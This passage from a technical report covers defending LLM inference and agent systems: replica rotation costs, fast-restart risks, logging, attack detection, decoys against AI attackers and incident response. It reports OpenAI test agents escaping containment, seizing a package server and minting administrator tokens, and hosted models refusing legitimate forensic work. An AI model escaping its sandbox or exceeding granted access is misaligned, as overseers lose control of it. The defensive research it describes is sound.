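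Neither paper tested language models, but there is some reason to expect the same problem with prompt injection. When Zhao and colleagues hid instructions in tool results, the attack succeeded every time on all five models they tried, so switching among those models would not have stopped it. Switching would also have meant processing each conversation again, since one model can't use another's KV cache.

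### Why few operators use it, and whether AI agents could change that

Hamlet and Lamb (2016), in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, observe that ten years of research had produced few widely used defenses other than ASLR. They suspect that most of the others disrupt things that users and administrators depend on. An unexpected change of network address, for example, drops open connections. ASLR avoids this because attackers need to know a program's memory addresses but its users don't.

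Cho and colleagues describe an expert survey with similar findings. Of the 39 techniques it covered, those that randomize memory layouts or instruction sets ranked best on cost and effectiveness, and those that randomize the network ranked worst. Cho and colleagues caution that the survey measured effectiveness only by the attacker's workload.

Operators can take a useful rule from Hamlet and Lamb's explanation, which is to change the things that attackers need and users don't. Short-lived credentials fit this rule well because programs can renew them without anyone noticing. Replacing replicas fits it less well because users lose cached work and may lose a reply in progress.

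*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) gives four other reasons. Changes have to come faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds, and people can't make them that quickly. Few people have the necessary expertise in compilers, runtime systems or networks. A design for one system rarely suits another. And nobody has a good general method for deciding what to change, how often, and what trade-offs to accept.

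They argue that AI agents could solve these problems by studying a system, writing different versions of its software, and scheduling the changes. This is one short case among 16 in their paper, and they report no experiment. Kubernetes can already do timed replacement without an AI agent. Agents could help more with producing different versions of software, which used to take too much skilled work. For example, they could write several independent versions of the code that reads requests in an inference server.

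That code would still need testing, and attackers can also use agents to identify each new version and adapt their exploits. An agent that could rewrite and redeploy production servers would also be an attractive target for attackers, and Ciocarlie and colleagues stress that agents with such duties must be secure. An operator who wants to try this could have the agent write the versions on an isolated machine and have a person test and sign them, so the agent never needs access to the cluster.

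## Setting the rotation interval and paying for it

A replica can't answer requests while the operator is replacing it. Frequent rotation shortens an intruder's stay but takes more GPUs out of service. The operator has to choose a *rotation interval*, the average time a replica serves between replacements, and then find enough capacity to make up for the GPUs that are out of service.

### The share of replicas in service

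Connell, Menascé and Albanese (2017), in *Performance Modeling of Moving Target Defenses*, derive a short formula for the cost. Each of c replicas serves for an average time 1/α, then spends an average time S out of service while the operator replaces it. Let X be the number of replacements per hour across the whole group. Little's law, a standard result about queues, says that the average number of items in a stage equals the rate at which they pass through it times the time each one spends there. On average, then, X/α replicas are in service and X·S are out, and the two numbers add up to c. The availability A is the share in service:

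A = (X/α) / (X/α + X·S) = 1/(1 + αS)

A replica that serves for 60 minutes and then takes 3.5 minutes to replace is available for 60 of every 63.5 minutes, or 94.5% of the time. This percentage doesn't depend on the group size, X, which cancels out. To reach a target availability A with a replacement time of S, the interval has to be at least S·A/(1 − A), which is 99 times S for a target of 99%.

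The researchers tested the formula on 20 virtual machines, using a controller that replaced each machine at random times with a fresh copy at a new network address. At an average interval of 200 seconds, the formula gave 69.6% availability and they measured 68.6%. At 25 seconds, it gave 13.2% and they measured 12.1%.

The agreement is good partly because the paper uses its own measured replacement times. It lists S as 120 seconds, but the availabilities in its table imply that S was about 87 seconds at the slowest rotation rate and 164 seconds at the fastest. This calculation is not in the paper. S probably rose because machines starting at the same time compete for the same disks and processors. If S had stayed at 87 seconds, availability at the fastest rate would have been 22% instead of 13%.

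GPU servers have the same problem. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that startup slowed as more copies of a model were started on one machine, up to eight. An operator who measures S by restarting one replica when load is low will therefore underestimate it for frequent rotation.

### When the average is enough but the moment isn't

In the 20-machine test, requests arrived at 10 per second and each took half a second, so the service needed more than five machines to keep up. With S at 120 seconds and an interval of 67 seconds, about seven machines are in service on average, but because they go out at random, five or fewer are left 22.5% of the time. Requests then pile up, and users keep waiting after the machines return until the queue clears.

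Connell and colleagues define *stability*, written ω, as the fraction of time that enough machines are in service to handle the average load. Here ω is 77.5%. They found that response times rose sharply after even a small drop in stability, so an operator should set a minimum for ω as well as for A. They suggest limiting how many machines can be out of service at once, but leave testing that to later work.

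### Where the time goes in a cold start

For an inference server, most of S is the *cold start*, the time from nothing running to the first answer. Yuan and colleagues measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for over 400 billion. Once running, the same servers began answering a 1,000-token prompt in under a second.

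*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each startup stage took for a 7-billion-weight model on a server that had never run it. The tests used vLLM with a fast weight loader.

| Stage | What the server does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | Loads its Python libraries | 7.5 s |
| Engine start | Starts a second process, which loads the libraries again and sets up the GPU | 17.2 s |
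| Weight loading | Copies the weights from disk to the GPU | 6.9 s |
| Compilation | Turns the model's Python code into fast GPU code | 24.4 s |
| Memory profiling | Does a trial run to see how much memory is left for the KV cache | 12.6 s |
| The remainder | Mostly records CUDA graphs | 5.7 s |

In tests of six models with 1 to 14 billion weights, loading the weights took only 5 to 11% of the cold start. Loading time matters more for larger models. In Yuan and colleagues' test of a 30-billion-weight model, with the compiled code already saved, loading the model took 58 of 107 seconds.

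A faster GPU does little to shorten startup. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) found in *Breaking the Ice* that startup keeps one CPU core busy almost throughout, and that most stages took about as long on an H100 as on a cheaper L40S. They also found that startup time varied more than fourfold between vLLM releases over 18 months, so the operator should measure S again after each upgrade.

### What restarts cost in production

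Dynamo is NVIDIA's open-source software for serving models across many GPUs. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin et al., 2026) covers 18 weeks of failures on one Dynamo cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 replicas. Replicas restarted 5,762 times, or about 46 times a day. The median restart took 3.5 minutes, longer than the slowest restart in the paper's lab tests, and the restarts used 2,967 GPU-hours in total.

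That is an average of 0.51 GPU-hours per restart. Rotating all 150 replicas every hour would take 3,600 restarts and lose about 1,850 GPU-hours a day, or about 8% of the cluster's capacity, the equivalent of 77 idle GPUs. Daily rotation would lose about 0.35%, or three GPUs.

At the median restart time of 3.5 minutes, the formula gives a loss of only 5.5% for hourly rotation. The 8% figure is higher because some restarts take much longer than the median, which brings the average to roughly five minutes with about six GPUs per replica. Even 8% may be too low, because these restarts happened inside existing pods. Rotation deletes the pod, so Kubernetes also has to place a new one and sometimes download its image.

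### Restarting in seconds

Saereesitthipitak and colleagues describe three ways to shorten a restart, which an operator can combine.

A *snapshot* is a copy of a server's processes and GPU state, saved to disk after the server has started and warmed up but before it takes any traffic. Later restarts load this copy instead of repeating the startup work. Used alone, a snapshot cut the restart time of a 27-billion-weight model on vLLM from 106 to 41 seconds. The largest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took longer to restart from a snapshot (190 seconds) than with an ordinary restart (157 seconds), because the snapshot included the weights and the software copied them back to the GPU slowly.

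The *GPU Memory Service* keeps the weights on the GPU between restarts. Weights normally disappear from GPU memory when the server's process ends, so a separate process on each GPU owns that memory and gives the inference server read-only access. When the server stops, its replacement attaches to the weights already there. With everything else restored from a snapshot, restarts took 17 to 35 seconds.

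A *shadow engine* is a standby inference server that has already started on the same GPUs as the active server. It shares the active server's weights and has no KV cache of its own until it takes over. Switching to the shadow took 4.6 to 6.2 seconds for four models on vLLM and SGLang, while ordinary restarts took 80 to 157 seconds. Each shadow uses 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory per GPU, which leaves less for the active server's KV cache.

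After a takeover, the operator needs a new shadow. Making one from a snapshot took 38 seconds and didn't noticeably slow the active server. Starting one from scratch took 157 seconds, during which the median wait for a first token rose from 1.3 to 6 seconds. If an operator rotated every five minutes without snapshots, responses would be this slow about half the time.

R6 Security's *AI Inference Is Static. Attackers Know It* advertises something similar for NVIDIA's NIM servers, with restarts about every 60 minutes and standby pods that cut the cold start to about 15 seconds. This is a vendor's claim, and the announcement doesn't specify the model or hardware. The 15-second figure is believable for small models, since Kim and colleagues cut cold starts to 11 to 21 seconds by preparing some of the work in advance and sharing the rest between servers.

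The table applies the formula to these restart times.

| Time to replace a replica | Available at five-minute interval | Hourly | Daily | Shortest interval for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds (shadow engine, rounded up) | 98% | 99.8% | 99.99% | 12 minutes |
| 15 seconds (R6 Security's claim) | 95% | 99.6% | 99.98% | 25 minutes |
| 50 seconds (under 10 billion weights) | 86% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 1.4 hours |
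| 160 seconds (about 70 billion) | 65% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 4.4 hours |
| 3.5 minutes (Dynamo's median) | 59% | 94.5% | 99.8% | 5.8 hours |
| 300 seconds (over 400 billion) | 50% | 92.3% | 99.7% | 8.3 hours |

Daily rotation adds acceptable overhead at any of these restart speeds. Hourly rotation adds little overhead only if restarts are fast, and a five-minute interval is hard to justify without a shadow engine.

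### Spare GPUs

Suppose a service needs ten replicas at its busiest, rotates each one hourly, and takes 3.5 minutes to replace it. If the service has 11 replicas and rotates them at random times, fewer than ten will be in service 12% of the time. With 12 replicas, this falls to 2.5%.

Replacing one replica at a time requires fewer spares. Eleven replacements take 38.5 minutes of each hour, so they never need to overlap, and 11 replicas are enough. At this speed, one spare can cover a group of up to 18. The controller can still choose the next replica at random. If a replica crashes during a replacement, the service will be one short, so an operator who can't tolerate that needs a second spare.

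Rotation is proportionally most expensive for small services. In one test by Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, two replicas shared a load too heavy for one. When one replica took 148 seconds to restart, the other ran out of KV cache after about 110 seconds. The median wait for a first token rose from 1.3 to about 20 seconds, and six requests failed. With a shadow engine, the replica was back in 5.8 seconds and one request failed. An operator with two busy replicas and no shadow engine has to pay for a third to rotate safely, which adds 50% to the GPU bill whether rotation is hourly or daily.

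### Long sessions and lost caches

Before stopping a replica, the gateway should send it no new requests and let it finish those in progress. This is called *draining*, and the time it takes counts toward S. At 25 milliseconds per token, the speed in NVIDIA's test, a 12,000-token reply takes five minutes. Adding that to a 3.5-minute restart would lower availability under hourly rotation from 94.5% to about 88%. The actual loss is smaller because the replica still does useful work while it drains.

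Draining needs a deadline, because an intruder could otherwise postpone the replacement indefinitely by keeping a request open. When the deadline passes, some legitimate users will lose a reply, and the gateway will have to send their requests to another replica.

An agent may work for hours, but each of its model calls is a separate request, so a replica only has to finish the current call before it is replaced. Replacing the agent runtime is more disruptive because it deletes the agent's files and stops its running programs. If tasks take two hours and the operator replaces runtimes at random, once an hour on average, only about 14% of tasks will finish without an interruption. *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses* (Connell, Pham and Philip, 2018) warns that its system would probably disrupt applications that need a stable connection. It is better to replace a runtime between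 tasks, which happens anyway if every job gets its own microVM. For tasks that run all day, the agent can regularly save its progress outside the runtime.

A new replica also starts with an empty KV cache, so it has to reread every conversation from the beginning. In NVIDIA's test, reading a 32,000-token prompt took about 1.3 seconds, a barely noticeable delay for one agent with a history that long. But the whole cache held 1.8 million tokens, equal to 56 such prompts, which would take about 75 seconds to reread. That is an upper limit, because not all of the text will be needed again, but it is about ten times as long as the seven-second takeover. At a five-minute interval, rereading could take up to a quarter of the replica's time, which would make the 98% in the table badly misleading.

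Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 92 papers that propose or test a defense for agents. Only 18 reported protection, usefulness, delay and token use together, and 36 discussed overhead without giving figures. Moving-target defense was the least studied category, with five papers.

Some research on when to switch configurations takes the switching cost as given. In *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023) represent the cost of each switch as a number from 0 to 1 and subtract it from a score for the damage avoided. They assume the operator has found that number in testing. An operator using their method would have to put lost GPU-hours and stolen prompts on the same scale, which is most of the difficulty.

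### What the operator gets in return

Connell and colleagues recommend rotating as fast as the limits on stability and response time allow. In their example of 20 machines that each take 60 seconds to replace, the interval is 43.5 seconds. By their formula, only 42% of the machines would then be in service.

The estimated benefit of rotation depends on an assumed curve for how quickly an attacker learns what they need, and nobody has measured that curve. If the attacker needs 100 seconds and learns at a steady rate, their chance of success within one interval is 43.5%, which makes the rotation look mediocre. If almost all the learning comes at the end, the chance is close to zero, and the same rotation looks excellent.

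The time an intruder needs to break in again is a better guide for setting the interval, because a tester can measure it. If the operator replaces a server at a fixed interval L and the intruder needs time r to break in again, the intruder controls the server for a fraction 1 − r/L of the time, or not at all if r is longer than L.

| Time the intruder needs to return | Five-minute timer | Hourly | Daily |
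|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 90% | 99.2% | 99.97% |
| 10 minutes | 0% | 83% | 99.3% |
| 50 minutes | 0% | 17% | 97% |
| 6 hours | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Cannot return | Gone after 2.5 minutes on average | After 30 minutes | After 12 hours |

An intruder with a working script for an unpatched flaw belongs in the first row. Hourly rotation cuts this intruder's time on the server by less than 1% and, with Dynamo's restart overhead, takes up 8% of the operator's GPUs. To keep the intruder out completely, the operator would have to replace the server every 30 seconds. Availability would then be 12.5% with 3.5-minute restarts and 81% with seven-second ones, and a new shadow engine wouldn't be ready in time.

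Rotation is worthwhile in the case in the last row, where an intruder got in with a stolen password that has since expired and nobody noticed. On a replica that would otherwise run for a month, daily rotation cuts the intruder's average remaining stay from about 15 days to 12 hours and uses 0.35% of the cluster. Hourly rotation shortens the stay by another 11.5 hours but uses over 20 times as much of the cluster.

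These percentages are for one server. If an intruder independently controls each of ten replicas 17% of the time, they control at least one of them 84% of the time, and one is enough to read some customers' prompts.

Connell, Pham and Philip use exponentially distributed replacement intervals so that an attacker can't predict the next change from the last one, but some of those intervals are very long, which benefits an intruder. The share of time under the intruder's control becomes e^(−αr). With an average interval of one hour, an intruder who needs 50 minutes to return controls the server 43% of the time, compared with 17% on a fixed timer. An intruder who can't return stays for an hour on average instead of half an hour.

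Small random shifts avoid most of this. If the interval varies evenly between 45 and 75 minutes, the 50-minute intruder is in control about 17% of the time, as with the fixed timer, but can't know exactly when the replacement will come. R6 Security's schedule of 60 minutes with some random variation is sensible in this respect.

An operator can estimate r by having a tester break into a test replica, script the attack, and time how long the script takes to break in again after a rotation. If it takes 30 seconds, the money is better spent finding and closing the flaw. If it takes several hours because the tester has to obtain a new credential each time, hourly rotation may be worth its cost.

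### Whether a fast restart leaves a clean server

After an ordinary rotation, the new server should share nothing with the old one except the trusted image. Each method of speeding up a restart also keeps something else from the old server. NVIDIA's researchers designed their method for servers that crash, and an intruder may be able to use what it keeps.

A shadow engine has been running beside the compromised server, possibly for the whole intrusion. If both run under the same account in the same container, the intruder may be able to change the shadow's files or memory before it takes over. Separate containers and accounts make this harder, but an intruder who controls the node can still change both.

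The weights stay in GPU memory, and the Memory Service lets inference servers map them only for reading. A server that tries to write to them by mistake crashes without changing them. But the mapping is in the server's own address space, so an intruder who controls the server might find a way to make it writable. The intruder could then alter the weights, and the changes would survive every fast restart. To detect this, the operator could have a separate trusted process compare a hash of the weights with a known value before another server takes over. Reading 133 gigabytes from GPU memory takes about a tenth of a second at 1.5 terabytes per second, and computing the hash would add to that.

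The operator takes a snapshot before the server accepts traffic, so it contains no customer's prompts, and no customer has had a chance to attack the server. But a restored server has the same memory layout every time, because CUDA graphs contain fixed memory addresses and the software has to put everything back where it was. This undoes address space layout randomization between restarts. In an attack like the one on vLLM's image decoder, a leaked address could still work days later, and on every other replica restored from the same snapshot. Any random secret that the server created before the snapshot will also be the same in every copy. Taking a new snapshot every day limits both problems and requires one full start per model each day.

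The operator also has to control who can create a snapshot. In NVIDIA's system, a privileged program on the node saves the server when a certain file appears in a directory it shares with the server. An intruder inside the server might create that file later and make the compromised server the copy that all future restarts use. It is safer to make snapshots on an isolated machine, sign them, and give the cluster read-only access to them.

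Reusing saved startup work carries a similar risk. Kabakibo and colleagues found that vLLM loads saved compiled code in 3 to 6 seconds, while generating and saving it again takes 11 to 21 seconds. If the saved code is on a disk that survives rotation and the server can write to it, an intruder can leave malicious code there for the next server to run. Kim and colleagues' system lets the first server that starts a model publish its compiled code for all the others, so one compromised server could spread malicious code to the whole cluster. The system also copies new server processes from a template process that keeps running, so any change an intruder makes to the template passes to every copy. The operator can keep most of the speed by compiling the code when building the image and including it in the signed image.

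A reasonable compromise is to use fast takeovers for frequent rotation and a full replacement once a day. The daily replacement should delete the pod, clear the GPU's memory, load the weights from checked files and start without a snapshot so that memory addresses change. With hourly takeovers of seven seconds and one full start of 3.5 minutes, each replica would be out of service for about six minutes a day, or 0.4% of the time, not counting the effect of lost caches.

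## Detecting an intrusion, evicting the attacker and recovering

Rotation can remove an intruder without anyone learning that there was one. To keep the intruder out, someone has to notice the break-in, work out how it happened and close the way in, which requires records from before the attack.

### Recording one task from end to end

The clerk's refund request passes through the runtime, the gateway, the inference server and the tool server. Each keeps its own log, and without a shared identifier nobody can tell which entries belong together. The runtime should therefore create a random *trace ID* for each task and send it with every request. An intruder in the runtime can forge this ID, so the gateway and tool server should also log the caller identity that they verified themselves.

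| Where | What to record beside the trace ID | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Verified caller, model, new prompt text, reply | Who asked, and what the model told the agent to do |
| Inference server | Replica, node, image digest, start time, errors, outgoing connections | Which copy answered, and whether it behaved oddly |
| Agent runtime | Programs started, files changed, destinations contacted, approvals | What the agent did outside its registered tools |
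| Tool server | Tool, full arguments, result, the token's user and scopes | What changed in the billing system, and on whose authority |

The arguments and results of tool calls are the most useful data for detecting an attack on an agent. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on recorded agent sessions. Given one attacked session and one normal one, a detector that saw only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, picked out the attacked session about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors that also saw the text of the arguments and results did so more than 89% of the time.

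Prompts take little storage if the gateway saves each piece of text only once. In the earlier example, an agent that makes 40 calls sends 860,000 tokens, but only about 41,000 of them are new. At four bytes per token, 25,000 such tasks a day would take up 86 gigabytes a day if the gateway saved complete prompts, or 4 gigabytes if it saved only new text. Over 90 days, that is 7.7 terabytes or 370 gigabytes.

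The loss of privacy is harder to accept, because the log becomes a second copy of everything customers typed. The intruder at NEAR AI found two customers' API keys in logs. The operator should remove known keys before writing each entry, encrypt the rest, and store it in an account where the servers can only add entries. Deleting the full text after 30 days limits the exposure, but if someone discovers an intrusion 40 days after it happened, only metadata will be left to study. An operator that promises not to keep prompts, as Apple does, gives up most of this evidence.

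### Harmless steps that add up to an attack

*AGATE* (2026) describes compositional attacks, in which the individual operations can all be legitimate and the harm comes from their order, arguments and who authorized them. Narayan and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a payee and transfers money. Customers do this every day, and it is theft only if the new payee is the attacker and the customer never asked for the transfer.

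A detector that examines one step at a time therefore has little evidence to work with. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) reports tests in which such detectors scored at most 0.26 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector that used the whole interaction scored much higher and took only 4.6 milliseconds on one CPU thread.

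ChainWatch, the July 2026 design by Narayan and colleagues, would sit between the MCP client and its tool servers and work in three steps:

1. It turns each call into 20 numbers. They describe the kind of action, how sensitive the arguments are, whether data came from an earlier call, the timing, and signs of tampering in the result.
2. A *hidden Markov model*, a statistical method for inferring hidden states from a series of observations, assigns the call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) and exfiltration.
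3. Five rules examine the last ten calls. Two of them block the next call: one when the agent reads something sensitive and sends it out within five calls, the other when it changes a configuration late in the sequence. The other three ask a person to look.

In the banking example, adding the payee would raise a warning because the stage jumps from two to four, and ChainWatch would then block the transfer.

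ChainWatch has no measured detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay, because it is only a design. Narayan and colleagues found no suitable dataset, so they traced five published attacks through the rules on paper and chose the feature values themselves. For one attack, which redirects WhatsApp messages, they describe the alert as critical, but the only rule they name gives a warning and doesn't block anything.

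The rule against reading and then sending is the most doubtful. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) found that a detector based on a similar pattern flagged about 41% of legitimate sessions. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails it to the team performs the same operations as one that steals it. Only the recipient differs, and the detector ignored recipients by design. An operator who builds such a rule should at least check each recipient against a list of known ones.

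### False alarms at a million calls a day

Suppose an operator's agents make a million tool calls a day, 100 of which belong to attacks, and a detector catches 90 of those 100. The table shows what happens at three false-alarm rates if a person spends five minutes on each alarm.

| Honest calls wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
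| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 16 hours |

Judging whole tasks instead of individual calls produces far fewer false alarms. If the million calls come from 25,000 tasks, a 1% error rate gives about 250 false alarms, or 21 hours of work. But a verdict on a finished task comes too late to stop it.

If a share π of sessions are attacks, and a detector flags a share T of the attacks and a share F of the honest sessions, the share of its alarms that are real is πT / (πT + (1 − π)F). Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to a detector that scores well on the usual measure, ranking an attacked session above an honest one 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one.

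This problem is hard to see in published tests, because attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the mixed test sets in the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, so an operator has to measure F on their own traffic.

The first sign of an attack can be a routine event, such as a package installation. In an attack that Microsoft reconstructed, credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package reached an inference pod. Pods in production clusters install packages thousands of times a day, so an alarm on every installation would be useless there. On a server with a read-only disk and a pinned image, however, no installation is normal, so every such alarm is worth investigating.

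### Planted credentials and other decoys

A decoy avoids most of the base-rate problem because honest users have no reason to touch it. The operator might leave a false provider key in a runtime's settings and raise an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The placeholders in Tracekit Box already work partly this way, because the tool's proxy records any attempt to send one to the wrong place.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested what a decoy adds to an ordinary repair. A small model with 4 billion parameters attacked a mock records service that leaked a real key, and stole the records in all 20 runs. Removing the leak reduced the thefts to zero. Replacing the real key with a false one also reduced them to zero, so the decoy added no measurable prevention, but it let the service identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 runs. The decoy's position also mattered. In an earlier trial,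 another model ignored decoys placed beside a real leak and used the leak.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) report the best-known experiments on automated attackers in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. They planted false version numbers, credentials, logs and web directories for an attacking model to read. Averaged over all techniques, a single planted item worked 55 to 68% of the time, depending on the model. They then ran PentestGPT, an attack tool using GPT-4o, against 11 practice machines, three times with ten planted items and three times without. With the planted items, no run got past the first stage. The agent never broke into four of the machines even without them, so the evidence that the defence works comes from the other seven.

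They also tried attackers that knew about the traps. An attacker fine-tuned to recognize traps fell for only 11% of them, but it also avoided 49% of harmless data, which would severely limit it. Another attacker, which combined several detection methods, fell for 14% of the traps. If the traps work independently, ten of them would still catch this second attacker 78% of the time.

The models in those tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, are now very old. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement of decoys, which newer attackers have faced. Before deployment, a model reads a web application's source code and plans false pages and credentials. A router then monitors each visitor. Once a visitor uses a decoy or attacks a spot the model marked as risky, the router sends all of that visitor's later requests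 to an isolated copy of the application.

| Attacker | Break-ins without decoys | Break-ins with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0, with 31 valid runs |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. In these tests, it ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Many of its exploits still worked, but on the copy rather than the original. On the first 40 tasks, the router typically identified ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds. Planning cost about $2 per application.

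Roh and colleagues ran each task once per setup and didn't compare the method with blocking the same visitors. An attacker who keeps changing identity might escape the router. The router never mistook honest traffic for an attacker, but that traffic came from a program that followed links and didn't log in, search or upload files. The isolated copy needs its own servers, so the method suits a gateway or workflow builder better than an inference server with eight GPUs.

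Decoys for AI services can also trigger false alarms. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the right key found the planted one, used it instead, and lost its access.

### Responding in order

OpenAI eventually traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own models, which had escaped from an internal security test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first took over Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about port scanning. On-call staff linked the scanning to the test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found an unauthorized account and plug-ins that ran commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7, and a day later agents were escaping through a different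 flaw.

A sound response has seven steps.

1. Isolate the affected replica or runtime. The gateway stops sending it work, and a control outside the machine blocks its traffic in both directions. It should stay switched on, because its memory disappears when it stops.
2. Copy the memory, the changed files and the logs to a place the intruder can't reach. Files that OpenAI preserved from an outside account contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped the companies realize that they were investigating the same incident.
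3. Revoke every credential the machine held, along with any key that signs credentials. On July 19, agents in another OpenAI test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache, and made themselves new administrator tokens. If copying memory takes more than a minute or so, revocation shouldn't wait for it.
4. Find the entry point by following trace IDs back from the first odd event.
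5. Repair the flaw, then repeat the attack to confirm that it fails.
6. Rebuild from images whose signatures and digests check out, including the nodes if the intruder could have reached them. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, but also began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage.
7. Restore service gradually with new credentials, and raise an alarm if anyone tries an old one.

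The fourth step can take the longest. Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log of the attack, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried hosted models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack data from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises others to vet such a model and have it ready before an attack.

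Evidence of an intrusion can mislead investigators. SANS, a security training organization, notes that Hugging Face's records were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that resembled real malware. It therefore prefers rebuilding from known-good images to reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That approach is right for deciding what to rebuild, but someone still has to find the flaw that let the attacker in, or the rebuilt servers will have it too.

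### Evidence that rotation erases

Routine rotation skips the first five steps and goes straight to the sixth. The evidence disappears with the old replica.

Rotation can also hide a repeated break-in. An intruder who returns ten minutes after every hourly replacement leaves 24 short traces a day, on 24 pods with different names. Each trace looks like a small oddity in logs sorted by pod, but grouping the logs by service, image digest and node reveals the pattern. If two successive replicas contact the same unknown address or acquire the same strange file, the flaw that let the intruder in is probably still open. The delay between a replica's start and the first such sign also measures how long the intruder needs to return.

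To keep the evidence, the rotation controller should first take the old replica out of service. A program on the node then records the replica's running programs, open connections and files that differ from the image. This program runs outside the pod so that an intruder in the pod can't easily falsify the record. If anything in the record is unexpected, the controller keeps the replica isolated until someone has copied its memory.

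Copying a replica's memory at every replacement would produce too much data. On a cluster like NVIDIA's, with 150 replicas and hourly rotation, copying 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory per replica would produce 230 terabytes a day. At 2 gigabytes per second, each copy would add 32 seconds to the replacement, lowering availability from 94.5% to 93.7% with 3.5-minute restarts. A 10-megabyte summary of each replica would produce only 36 gigabytes a day. Memory copies contain prompts and keys, so they need at least as much protection as the logs. The host can't copy the memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the owner would have to build a capture tool into the approved image.

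### Automatic eviction or human approval

Automatic responses are much faster. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's valid token within 0.3 seconds of the attacker logging in to a decoy. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents took 7,677 actions on Saturday, July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds. At that rate, they would have taken about 53 more actions while a responder spent ten minutes approving an eviction, and the 86-second theft Microsoft described would have finished in that time.

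But when the response is automatic, a false alarm does damage just as quickly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested programs that look for prompt injection in tool results. Two popular ones, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, would have stopped 69% and 60% of legitimate tasks in one benchmark, while another would have stopped none. Attackers can also trigger an automatic response on purpose, just as they can trigger account lockouts.

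The choice should depend on how much each action disrupts and how easily someone can undo it.

| Response | Who decides | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one tool call | Automatic | One task waits |
| Suspend one agent's tokens for 15 minutes | Automatic | One task stops and may have to start again |
| Isolate one replica | Automatic, with a limit on how many at once | Some replies fail, and the service is one replica short |
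| Revoke a provider key that many applications share | A person | Every application behind that gateway stops |
| Shut down a cluster | A person with standing authority to do it | The whole service is down |

With 250 false alarms a day, automatic suspension would interrupt 1% of the 25,000 tasks. Having a person check each alarm first would take 21 hours of work a day and leave real intruders active in the meantime.

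Human approval works only if someone is awake and allowed to act. After its weekend intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day. People can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27. Automatically pausing that test until someone had explained the port scan would have delayed some research, but it might have exposed the takeover of Artifactory a week earlier.
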